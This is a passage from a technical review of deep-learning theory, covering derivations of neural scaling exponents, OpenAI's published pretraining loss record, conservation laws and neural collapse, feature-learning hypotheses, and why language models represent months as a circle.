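The amount of text also limits how many quanta a network can learn. If a quantum must occur some fixed number of times in the training data before the network learns it, then a network trained on D tokens learns every quantum with a frequency above roughly 1/D. There are about D^(1/α) of these, so the loss falls as D^(−(α−1)/α). If capacity is proportional to the number of parameters N and the loss falls as N^(−a), it should therefore fall with data as D^(−a/(1+a)). The refitted Chinchilla law has a = 0.35, which implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted one is 0.37. So at least the simplest version of the model doesn't describe those runs well.

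Alexander Maloney, Daniel Roberts and James Sully solved a related model in 2022, in which the features are directions in the data and the variance along successive directions follows a power law. The loss therefore also falls as a power law, then levels off where the power law in the data ends. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) lists several simple tasks for which theorists have since proved that the quantization picture holds, including a set of parity problems and a model of associative memory.

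As with sparse autoencoders, the derivation fails for Zipf's law, which word and token frequencies approximately follow (α close to 1). With n = 50,000 features, the resulting curve is logarithmic, and its slope on log-log axes steepens from −0.22 at m = 500 to −0.43 at m = 5,000. Defenders of the data account can reply that quanta are not tokens and may have a steeper distribution, but researchers have no agreed way to count quanta in a language model.

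### Interference as the source of the loss

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested both accounts in the toy model of superposition. They used networks with 10 to 100 dimensions and 1,000 features, where the i-th most common feature had a frequency proportional to i^(−α). They controlled the degree of superposition with weight decay. Strong decay shrinks the vectors of rare features to zero, so the network represents only about as many features as it has dimensions. Negative decay pushes every feature's vector towards length 1, so the network represents nearly all of them.

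With little superposition, the loss closely matched the combined frequency of the dropped features. In the networks that kept exactly the m most common features, the fitted exponent was close to α − 1. Liu and colleagues call this "power law in, power law out".

With strong superposition, the loss was much lower and fell as about 1/m when the feature frequencies were fairly even, whether or not they followed a power law. This is because interference depends on the squared overlap between feature directions, which averages about 1/m, so doubling the width m halves the interference regardless of how common the features are.

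When the frequencies were very uneven, the exponent rose above 1 and came close to 2(α − 1). At most about m²/2 directions in m dimensions can all have the same small overlap with one another. To explain the exponent, Liu and colleagues conjecture that the m²/2 most common features occupy these directions and cause negligible error. The loss would then come from the remaining features, whose combined frequency falls as m^(−2(α−1)).

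This explanation is incomplete because the common features still cause an error of order 1/m. For α above 1.5, that error falls more slowly with width than the rest, so it should eventually dominate. m²/2 also exceeds the 1,000 available features once the width reaches 45, so the argument can only apply to the narrower networks in the experiment. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not solve the toy model. Guo and colleagues later derived the 1/m law for equally common features, above their critical width.

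### Overlaps in real language models

To apply the theory to language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and its output vector as the feature's direction. They measured these vectors in four model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap between vectors fell roughly as 1/m in all four families.

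That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because random directions also give 1/m, and the Welch bound for 50,000 tokens in 4,000 dimensions is only slightly lower, at 0.92/m. The measurement does rule out heavy clustering of the vectors, which would make the overlap larger, but it can't establish that the overlaps cause the loss.

The loss itself is a better test. Liu and colleagues evaluated the models on four collections of text and fitted

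L = C / m^a + a constant

where the constant depends on the model family and the text. The exponent a came out at 0.91 ± 0.04, which is close to 1, although the difference is slightly more than twice the stated error. They also converted the refitted Chinchilla exponent for parameters into one for width. In the Chinchilla models, N grows as m^2.52, so an exponent of 0.35 in N is the same as one of 0.88 ± 0.06 in m.

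The main weakness of the evidence is that wider models are usually deeper too. A loss that falls as m^(−0.9) is therefore the same curve as one that falls as N^(−0.35), and any theory that explains the second also explains the first. To isolate the effect of width, researchers would have to vary it at fixed depth and train long enough for the other sources of error to become small.

The theory makes one prediction well outside the fitted range. If tokens are the features, the part of the loss due to width should deviate from a power law and vanish once the width reaches the vocabulary size. But Liu and colleagues note that language may contain many more independent features than tokens, so the power law could continue.

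### Fixed exponents for width, depth and time

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, extend the geometric account to the whole loss:

L = c_τ / τ^(1/3) + c_m / m + c_ℓ / ℓ + L₀

Here ℓ is the number of layers, and τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. They argue that the three exponents are the same for all current large language models, and that data and architecture change only the coefficients c_τ, c_m and c_ℓ and the floor L₀. They call this a universality class, defining it by the shared exponents without deriving it from a renormalization flow.

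The exponent for time comes from softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. A simple case shows how an exponent of 1/3 can arise. Suppose there are two candidate tokens, and the correct one's score is higher by βΔ, where Δ is a fixed margin for each context and training only increases the overall scale β. The loss for one context is log(1 + e^(−βΔ)). If the margins are spread evenly down to zero, the average loss is proportional to 1/β. Gradient descent then increases β at a rate proportional to 1/β², so β grows with time τ as τ^(1/3) and the loss falls as τ^(−1/3).

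The result depends on how common near-ties are, but on little else about the data. If the frequency of contexts with a margin near Δ were proportional to Δ, the same calculation would give an exponent of 1/2.

If layers make similar small corrections with independent errors, the errors average out as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the depth. If the layers instead approximate one smooth process in small steps, the exponent changes and the error falls as ℓ^(−3). Liu and Gore chose the first assumption because measurements favour 1/ℓ, so the depth exponent is only partly a prediction.

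A transformer has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters, and for a fixed N the formula gives the lowest loss at m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ). Width and depth then both grow as N^(1/3), so the excess loss, meaning the loss above the floor, falls as N^(−1/3). If the amount of text D is proportional to τ, the excess loss also falls as D^(−1/3). Training compute is about 6ND, so with the best split between model size and text, the excess loss falls as compute to the power −1/6, and halving it takes 64 times as much compute.

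Liu and Gore tested the formula on the eight Pythia models, using 13 checkpoints from each training run. When they let the exponent for time vary in four of the models, the fitted values were between 0.31 and 0.37. This is the best evidence for the theory, because the fit could easily have given other values. The evidence for width and depth is much weaker, since they fitted three constants to the final losses of only six models. They acknowledge this and add data from Chinchilla, where the formula also fits well once they exclude the runs with too little training. In a third family, Farseer, width is exactly proportional to depth, so a fit can't separate the two terms.

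### Predicting the exponent from text

Cagnetta and colleagues take the opposite approach and calculate the exponent for the amount of text from two measurable properties of the text itself. The first is how much a longer context helps. Let H_n be the uncertainty (entropy) about the next token for a reader who knows the previous n tokens and the statistics of the language perfectly. The second is the strength of the correlation between tokens n positions apart, which they measure by the largest singular value of a matrix of co-occurrence statistics. They assume that both follow power laws:

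H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ), and correlation ∝ n^(−β)

A network that trains on P tokens can only learn from correlations that stand out from chance, and chance fluctuations in the counts shrink as 1/√P. The correlation at distance n is detectable as long as n^(−β) is larger than about P^(−1/2), so the longest usable context is

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

If the network quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, its loss is close to H_n at n = n*. Substituting n* into the first power law gives

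L − H_∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured the two exponents on TinyStories, short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. For TinyStories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88. Ten times as much text therefore lengthens the usable context by a factor of 10^(0.57), or 3.7, which cuts the excess loss by a factor of 3.7^(0.325), or 1.5. For WikiText, γ is 0.265 and β is 0.94.

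| | Exponent for text | Excess loss left after 10 times more text | Text needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, predicted | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 65% | 42 times |
| WikiText, predicted | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 72% | 136 times |
| Liu and Gore, any text | 1/3 | 46% | 8 times |

They then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models on different amounts of each text. On WikiText, the measured exponent agreed with the prediction, within error, across all 8 data points. On TinyStories, it agreed for as many as 10 of the first 12. The theory also predicts the loss at each context length. If you multiply the loss at length n by n^γ and divide the amount of text by n^(2β), the curves for all lengths should coincide, and they largely did.

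This is much closer to Bohr's derivation than to a fitted curve, because Cagnetta and colleagues take γ and β from the text instead of fitting them to the learning curve. But their estimate of γ still relies on trained language models. Nobody can count every possible context of 20 tokens, so they estimated γ from the models' losses. Several quite different kinds of model gave nearly the same value, which suggests that γ is a property of the text.

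Some questions remain open. The correlations in WikiText follow one exponent up to a distance of about 32 tokens and another beyond it, and the theory uses the first. For the LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, the curves coincided best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, but the value measured from the text is 0.88. A β of 0.65 would imply a learning-curve exponent of 0.25, yet the model's learning curve was compatible with 0.185. The experiments tested contexts of only a few tens of tokens, while current models use more than 100,000.

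Cagnetta and colleagues also refer to universality classes, but in their version many deep architectures share an exponent on the same text, and the exponent changes with the text. In Liu and Gore's version, the exponent also stays the same across texts.

### Early and late training

Liu and Gore suggest that each exponent may be right at a different stage of training. Early on, a model's output probabilities are fairly flat, softmax behaves almost linearly, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the probabilities become peaked and the exponent becomes 1/3. They point out that exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 agree with early training of language models.

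But the two exponents come from different experiments. Liu and Gore follow the loss over the steps of a single training run, while Cagnetta and colleagues train a separate model for each amount of text, with enough compute that only the text limits the result. Training on a small amount of text is therefore not the same as being at an early stage of training.

The order of the stages is also a problem. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula limits how much a network can learn from a given amount of text, however many training steps it takes. If a model started at this limit and its loss then fell with an exponent of 1/3, a thousand times more text would reduce the excess loss to 10 percent of its starting value, below the 28 percent that the formula allows on TinyStories. A shallow slope should therefore come after a steep one, not before it. The proposal could still work if γ/(2β) were larger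 at longer distances, or if some architectures can beat the limit, which Cagnetta and colleagues consider possible.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the two papers treat the loss floor. Liu and Gore subtract a fitted floor before they measure a slope, while Cagnetta and colleagues compare their prediction with the total loss. If the loss above the floor falls with exponent 1/3 and makes up half of the total, the total falls with a local exponent of 1/6, or about 0.17, which is within Cagnetta and colleagues' range. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found that leaving out the floor can make a fitted exponent less than half its proper size. But subtracting a floor from H_n would also increase γ, so the prediction might rise along with the measurement. A simple first test would be to repeat both analyses on the same runs, with and without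 a floor.

### Power laws from data without power laws

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether a power law in the loss requires one in the data. They built a random graph of about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 edges, in which every possible edge was equally likely, and generated sequences by walking from each node to a randomly chosen neighbour. The nodes occur about equally often in these sequences, and correlations decay exponentially with distance, so the data contain no power laws.

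Small transformers trained to predict the next node still had losses that fell as power laws in model size and amount of data, with average exponents of 1.03 and 0.75. A power law fitted much better than an exponential curve, with a squared error about 7 times smaller for model size and 24 times smaller for data. The comparison included only these two curves, so others might fit just as well.

A power law in the amount of data, D, is not very surprising here, because the task amounts to learning a table of probabilities. A program that counted transitions would have an excess loss proportional to 1/D, since the squared error of an average shrinks at that rate. The transformers' excess loss fell more slowly, with an exponent of 0.75. The experiment shows that power laws in loss can arise without power laws in the data, but it does not show where the exponents for real language come from.

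In a second, more direct test, Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on English web text and on text generated by progressively simpler models, down to one in which each token depends only on the one before. The exponent for model size changed steadily as the data became simpler, while the exponent for the amount of data stayed near 0.5.

Neither theory predicts this. Liu and Gore cite the random-graph result as support, but a size exponent that depends on the text conflicts with their fixed exponents, unless two-layer models are too small for their formula to apply. The exponent of 0.5 is also larger than 1/3 and larger than any exponent Cagnetta and colleagues predicted. The mismatch may come partly from how Barkeshli and colleagues fit their curves. They hold model size fixed while they vary the data, and they give each size its own floor and exponent, whereas the Chinchilla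 formula uses one floor and one exponent for all sizes.

### What a scaling law holds fixed

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5, measured after pretraining on text and before any further training. Pachocki (2026) proposed loss as a common measure of progress for AI developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for one of the later models (overfeed.news, 2026, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*). These values mean the models typically gave the right token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively.

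The decline has sped up. OpenAI measured every loss on the same sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

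The record plots loss against date, so the accelerating fall in loss does not show that a scaling law broke. A scaling law relates loss to model size, amount of text or compute while the architecture, the kind of text and the training method stay the same, and OpenAI changed all of these between models. If only compute had changed, and had grown by a constant factor each year, then under a power law with a floor the loss would have fallen by less each year. The acceleration must therefore come from faster growth in compute, from better methods or data, or from a flaw in the measurement.

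There are plausible candidates for each. The forum post *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, after GPT-4. If a model assigns the same probability to a passage but divides it into 900 tokens instead of 1,000, its loss per token rises from 0.90 to 1.00. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the new tokenizer could hide progress before 2026 and make the later drop look sharper.

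The record also can't determine an exponent, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the compute and nobody at all knows the floor. Suppose Liu and Gore's exponent of 1/6 for compute is right. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would then be worth the following increase in compute at GPT-4's level of efficiency:

| Assumed floor | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 15 times |
| 0.7 | 1,800 times |

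Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with the corresponding curve for Anthropic's models, which also falls over time. A second company's record is useful, but both curves plot loss against time.

A scaling law holds training data and model design fixed, and controlled experiments show how much these can matter. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public training texts and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models with various amounts of compute. At the largest budget, 10¹⁹ operations, better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and better model designs helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. They compared benchmark scores instead of losses because the models had trained on different kinds of text.

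In Liu and Gore's theory, all such improvements change only the coefficients, so each should be equivalent to multiplying compute by the same factor at every scale. But *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes many improvements as more valuable at larger scales. In its hypothetical example, a new architecture is equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by 4 in a run of 10²⁵. If the gain grew as a power of compute between those scales, the exponent for compute would be about 11 percent larger than with the old architecture. Measuring one real improvement over such a wide range would directly test whether architecture can change the exponents.

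## Regularities derived from the equations of training

Both accounts of scaling exponents assume something about what a trained network represents. Other theorists start from gradient descent and derive how its updates change representations. They have exact results for networks without nonlinear functions and partial results for ordinary networks.

### A quantity that training conserves

In a deep linear network, every layer just multiplies its input by a matrix, so the output is Wₙ…W₂W₁x. The network can only compute linear functions of x, but its training is nonlinear because the matrices multiply one another. Theorists usually study it under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

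The loss depends on W₁ and W₂ only through their product W₂W₁. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to this product. By the chain rule,

dW₁/dt = −W₂ᵀG and dW₂/dt = −GW₁ᵀ

The product rule then gives W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ the same rate of change, −(W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ + W₁GᵀW₂). Their difference therefore never changes:

Q = W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ = constant

The same holds for every pair of consecutive layers. The data and the loss function enter only through G, which cancels, so the law holds for any data and any differentiable loss.

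The conserved quantity Q comes from a symmetry. Replacing W₁ with TW₁ and W₂ with W₂T⁻¹, for any invertible matrix T, leaves the product W₂W₁ and the loss unchanged. In physics, Emmy Noether's theorem connects continuous symmetries with conserved quantities such as energy, and *Noether* (2021) derives Q by a similar argument. ReLU networks have a smaller symmetry. For example, doubling all the weights going into a neuron and halving all those coming out leaves the network's output unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) gives the corresponding conserved quantity, the difference between the squared lengths of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Simon and colleagues list others for attention and normalization layers.

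Because of this law, a network's representations depend on its starting weights. Suppose a network with one unit per layer and output wux is trained to compute 2x. The conserved quantity is u² − w². If training starts at u = √3 and w = 0, it ends at u = 2 and w = 1. If u and w start equal and small, both end at about 1.41. The two trained networks compute the same function, but the representation ux is 41 percent larger in the first.

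A network is balanced when Q is zero for every pair of layers. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) shows that all layers of a balanced network stretch their inputs by the same set of factors, along matching directions. For example, if a balanced three-layer network amplifies a pattern eightfold, each layer doubles it.

Real training takes finite steps, and *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) notes that the law then fails. Repeating the algebra with learning rate η leaves a remainder:

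Q(t+1) = Q(t) + η² (W₂ᵀGGᵀW₂ − W₁GᵀGW₁ᵀ)

The remainder is small but can add up over a long training run. Weight decay also removes the imbalance. With decay strength λ, Q shrinks as e^(−2λt). *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) takes this result from earlier work.

### Neural collapse

The next regularity came from measurements. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained image classifiers well past the point where they made almost no errors on the training images. They looked at the representations just before the output layer and found four trends, which they named neural collapse:

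1. The representations of all training images in a class converge to the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from their overall average, converge to equal lengths and equal angles, forming a regular simplex (a triangle for three classes, a tetrahedron for four).
3. The output layer's vector for each class converges to the same direction as the class mean.
4. The network ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

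The number of classes, C, determines the angle, with no constant to fit. If C vectors of length 1 add up to zero and all pairs have the same cosine, then 0 = C + C(C − 1) cos, so the cosine is −1/(C − 1). For ten classes it is −1/9. Papyan and colleagues found this pattern with three architectures on seven datasets. They trained 480 networks, mostly to choose the learning rate, so the evidence consists of 21 combinations of architecture and dataset.

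*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) derived the simplex for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, with weight decay. It assumed that the earlier layers are flexible enough to produce any representation, so training can set each image's vector freely. Cross-entropy rewards separating the classes, and weight decay penalizes long vectors. Variation within a class adds length without lowering the loss. Because all classes are equally common, the best arrangement is symmetric across them and spreads them as widely as possible. The paper proved that the simplex is the only global minimum, apart from rotations, and that at every other point where the gradient vanishes, the loss still decreases in some direction. A training method that can escape such points will therefore find the simplex.

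They also used the result to simplify a ResNet-18. They fixed its output layer as a simplex from the start and reduced the width to the number of classes. The network performed as well as before and used over 20 percent less memory.

*Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) criticizes the assumption of free representations because it removes the data from the problem. The paper instead proves collapse for complete networks that have a wide first layer and end in at least two linear layers. Weight decay balances those last layers, and together with a low training error this makes the variation within classes disappear. Proving that the class means also form a simplex requires further conditions on the solution that training finds.

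A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each possible next token. But Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, point out that it violates all four of the usual conditions for collapse. They trained small language models on TinyStories:

| Condition | Language models on TinyStories |
|---|---|
| At most one more class than dimensions | 29,233 tokens in 64 to 1,024 dimensions |
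| Equally common classes | 16,000 examples per token on average, with a standard deviation of over 32,000 |
| Similar inputs have the same label | A comma follows "Once upon a time" only three quarters of the time |
| Training continues until the loss is almost zero | 1 to 10 passes through the text |

A simplex is impossible here because, by the Welch bound, 29,233 directions in 1,024 dimensions must have a typical overlap of at least 0.03, whereas a simplex would require about 0.00003. Some of the trends still appeared, with larger models and longer training giving less variation within classes and more evenly spread class means. But the class means did not line up more closely with the output vectors. The derivation therefore explains a regularity of image classifiers but at most a tendency in language models, and the largest language model tested had only 205 million parameters.

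### The neural feature ansatz

Neural collapse concerns the last layer. For the first, Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed the neural feature ansatz in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). (An ansatz is an assumed form for a solution.) Let ∇f(x) be the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input, and let A be the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ over the data. For any direction z, zᵀAz measures how strongly the output responds to small changes of the input along z. The ansatz is

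W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ A^α

The first layer therefore amplifies the input directions that most affect the output. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed the same relation for deeper layers, with each layer's input in place of x.

In a balanced linear network, the ansatz follows from the conservation law. With two layers, A = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁. Balance lets us replace W₂ᵀW₂ with W₁W₁ᵀ, so A = (W₁ᵀW₁)² and α is exactly ½. Tansley and colleagues extended this to n layers, where α is 1/n, and to unbalanced starting weights if training includes weight decay.

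For nonlinear networks, α is chosen rather than predicted. Simon and colleagues write the ansatz with α = 1, while *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) uses ½. The latter adds that the cosine similarity between the two sides of the ansatz is usually high but below 1, and that it depends on the architecture, data, starting weights and training.

Tansley and colleagues also found a counterexample, the function ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). It needs only two hidden neurons, one for each input, so W₁ᵀW₁ is the identity matrix. If positive and negative inputs are equally likely, A has ½ on the diagonal and ¼ off it. Its eigenvalues are ¾ and ¼, and no positive power makes them equal, so the ansatz fails for every α. Yet with α = ½, the two sides of the ansatz have a cosine similarity of 0.97. In another of their experiments, with five linear layers, the similarity was already 0.915 before training.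 A high similarity is therefore weak evidence for the ansatz unless researchers compare it with the value for untrained weights.

Better evidence comes from using A without a neural network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues built a method that alternates between fitting a kernel machine (a classical statistical model) and reweighting its inputs by A. *Emergence in non-neural models* reports that this method, like neural networks, learns modular arithmetic with a delayed jump in accuracy. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) connects A with collapse in earlier layers.

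*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) offers an exact alternative. Consider any layer that multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to Wh. Training with weight decay can only stop when λW = −avg(δhᵀ). Multiplying by Wᵀ gives

λ WᵀW = −avg((Wᵀδ) hᵀ)

where Wᵀδ is the gradient with respect to h. This requires no assumption about the architecture beyond the matrix multiplication. But the right-hand side contains the representations as well as the gradients, so to recover the ansatz one needs a relation between the two.

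### The canonical representation hypothesis

Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, propose such a relation. For a layer with input h and output h′ = Wh, let g and g′ be the gradients of the loss with respect to h and h′. Their canonical representation hypothesis is that, after training,

avg(hhᵀ) ∝ avg(ggᵀ) ∝ WᵀW

avg(h′h′ᵀ) ∝ avg(g′g′ᵀ) ∝ WWᵀ

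Each line relates three matrices in pairs, giving six relations in all. They hold because two effects cancel once training reaches a steady state. Weight decay shrinks the representations, while gradient noise spreads them out along the directions in which gradients are large.

If the gradients at the outputs are equally large in every direction and uncorrelated, the hypothesis is equivalent to neural collapse in a classifier that fits its training data perfectly. Under the same condition, the relation between ggᵀ and WᵀW is the ansatz with α = 1. Otherwise the relation and the ansatz differ, and Ziyin and colleagues argue that their relation is more fundamental. Expressing one of a network's outputs in different units, and adjusting the loss to match, does not affect training. Their relation is the same for both versions of the network, but the ansatz cannot hold for both.

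In the final layers of a ResNet-18, all six relations held well, with correlations above 0.7. In a transformer with 100 million parameters, representations and gradients were much better aligned than random matrices, which scored 0.14. The theory has several weak points, though:

- It assumes that representations have about the same length for every input. A plot of individual neurons in one experiment shows three branches where this assumption predicts one.
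- Its steady-state conditions conflict, because together they require updates without any randomness, and training on small batches never stops being random.
- If all six relations hold exactly, the layer only rotates its input and discards some directions. They can therefore only be exact for layers that have stopped doing much computation.

When only some of the relations hold, Ziyin and colleagues predict power laws between the eigenvalues of the matrices. Nearly all the positive exponents they measured were between 1/3 and 3, as predicted. In the transformer, the exponent between representations and gradients was about 3 in the first layer, 2 in the second and 1 after that. But the theory allows at least 22 combinations of relations and doesn't predict which one each layer will have, so the exponents are only partly derived.

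### A proof that two networks converge

If noise in training shapes representations, it might also explain why separate networks agree. In the finite-step formula for Q, the drift stops on average when

W₂ᵀ avg(GGᵀ) W₂ = W₁ avg(GᵀG) W₁ᵀ

*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) derives this condition differently. Stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a few examples, approximately minimizes the loss plus η times the average squared length of the gradient. Many settings of a deep linear network's weights compute the same function, and the extra term determines which of them training reaches.

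Suppose two networks, each with two layers, must output x₁ and x₂, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the training labels contain random noise. Network A receives (x₁, x₂) and network B receives (x₁, 4x₂). Let u and w be the factors by which B's first and second layers multiply its second input, so that 4uw = 1. With weight decay and no gradient noise, u and w both equal ½, and B represents x₂ as 2x₂. With gradient noise, w is proportional to 4u instead of u, because the gradients for this input are four times larger. B's first layer then scales x₁ and x₂ equally, which removes the distortion.

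| Training | A represents | B represents | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, no gradient noise | (x₁, x₂) | (x₁, 2x₂) | 0.86 |
| Gradient noise, no weight decay | (x₁, x₂) | (x₁, x₂) | 1 |

Ziyin and Chuang prove that the representations are the same up to rotation and overall scale. The result holds for sufficiently wide networks of any depth, for any invertible transformation of the inputs, and for every pair of hidden layers. The proof identifies the best solutions of the approximate objective but doesn't show that training reaches them, although Ziyin and Chuang report that experiments on deep linear networks confirm the result.

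None of the three causes that Huh and colleagues suggested for the Platonic representation hypothesis contributes to the agreement here, because all the competing solutions compute the same function. The agreement is also fragile, and Ziyin and Chuang list six things that break it, including gradient flow (where Q preserves the starting weights), a transformation of the labels instead of the inputs, and data in which each network sees some features that the other doesn't.

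Weight decay also breaks the agreement, as *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) had already proved. Shi, Han and colleagues found that weight decay made separate runs of a linear network agree, but those runs used the same data. The two results are compatible because weight decay removes the influence of the starting weights but not the influence of differences in the inputs. Most large networks train with weight decay, and on data that differ by more than an invertible matrix, so the theorem is better evidence that noise can produce agreement than that it does so in practice.

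### Learning mechanics and its critics

Simon and colleagues want to build such results into a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. They say it should be fundamental (derived from the training process), mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble (explicit about where it fails). By comprehensive, they mean that it should cover training, representations and final weights in one picture, not that it should describe everything.

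Some researchers expect some laws of neural networks to begin as measured regularities that theorists explain later, as Kepler's and Boyle's laws did. They think simple laws are most likely to hold for aggregates over many weights or examples, such as the loss. One of their examples is the edge of stability. When networks train on all their data at once, the sharpness of the loss (its largest curvature) typically rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stays there. The value 2/η can be derived from a simple loss ½sθ² with curvature s. Each training step multiplies θ by 1 − ηs, so training diverges once s exceeds 2/η. Theorists can also explain why real networks stay near this threshold instead of diverging, but they can't yet explain why the curvature rises in the first place in realistic networks.

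Simon and colleagues list this as one of ten open problems. There is also no general solvable model that is nonlinear in both its parameters and its data, and no agreed mathematical definition of a feature. Nobody has established whether finite networks are just approximations to infinitely large ones, as much of the theory assumes. Simon and colleagues also describe the existing explanations of the neural feature ansatz as only partial.

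Critics object that the networks in these theories are primitive compared with frontier language models, and that the theories mostly explain what experimenters already knew. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of language models will take a long time, but answer that theories of the parts are already useful. Their best example is a rule for how learning rates and starting weights should change with a network's width, which lets engineers tune a small network and reuse the settings on a large one. The rule is a success, but toy models lead to much of the same rule, and it explains little about what a network represents.

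A second objection is that we need a theory of data instead of a theory of training. Simon and colleagues reply that we have to combine the structure in the data with an account of how a network learns it. The derivations above give the critics some support. The conservation law holds for any data, and the first derivation of neural collapse leaves the data out, so neither can explain why a network represents months as a circle. The derivation of word2vec's embeddings combines equations for learning with a matrix of word statistics that determines what the network learns. Theorists don't yet know which statistics would replace that matrix for large language models.

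## Whether regularities come from the data or from learning

Some critics of learning mechanics expect the data to explain representations better than the training process does. Experiments can help separate the effects of data and training. If a pattern survives after researchers remove some structure from the text, that structure wasn't necessary for it. If the pattern appears in an untrained network, learning wasn't necessary either. And if it disappears when only the architecture or the optimizer changes, the data alone can't explain it.

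### Why the months form a circle

Language models represent the months in a circle, and Karkada and colleagues (2026) derived this circle from text. They assume that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the interval between them. January and February should then occur together as often, relative to chance, as November and December.

The four seasons are a smaller example. Word2vec approximately factorizes a co-occurrence matrix, M*. Suppose that in M* each season has a value of 1 with itself, 0.4 with each neighbouring season and 0 with the opposite season.

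| | spring | summer | autumn | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **spring** | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **summer** | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **autumn** | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| **winter** | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row is the one above it shifted by one place, which makes the matrix circulant. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 0, −1, 0) or (0, 1, 0, −1) gives the same vector back, so both are eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1. Their entries are the cosines and sines, respectively, of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The other two eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.8, and (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.2.

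To get the embeddings, we rescale each eigenvector to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The constant pattern is the same for every season, so we can leave it out:

| | Cosine | Sine | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| spring | 0.71 | 0 | 0.22 |
| summer | 0 | 0.71 | −0.22 |
| autumn | −0.71 | 0 | 0.22 |
| winter | 0 | −0.71 | −0.22 |

In the first two coordinates, the seasons lie on a circle in the right order. The third coordinate bends the circle into a saddle. Changing the co-occurrence rates changes the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors, as long as the matrix stays circulant.

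For the twelve months, the eigenvectors are waves with one, two, three or more cycles per year. The slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues because co-occurrence falls smoothly as months get further apart, so the circle takes up the leading two dimensions. On Wikipedia this fall is roughly exponential, so the wave with k cycles has an amplitude proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²k²), where σ is the interval over which co-occurrence decays, in units of half a year. With σ = 1, the second wave is about half as large as the first. Karkada and colleagues estimate σ from the word counts, so they fit no parameters to the embeddings.

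The predicted shapes matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of the language model Gemma 2 2B. They also matched for the years from 1700 to 2020, which form an open curve because years don't recur in a cycle. The theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute size. It also misses the kinks in the curve for the years at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers so heavily that the symmetry no longer holds.

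"May" is another exception. Because it is also a verb, it distorts the circle of months in word embeddings. In Gemma, the circle becomes more regular from layer to layer if the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month. A theory of word pairs can't explain this use of context. Karkada and colleagues also say that the geometry of hierarchical concepts remains unexplained.

### The circle without the month pairs

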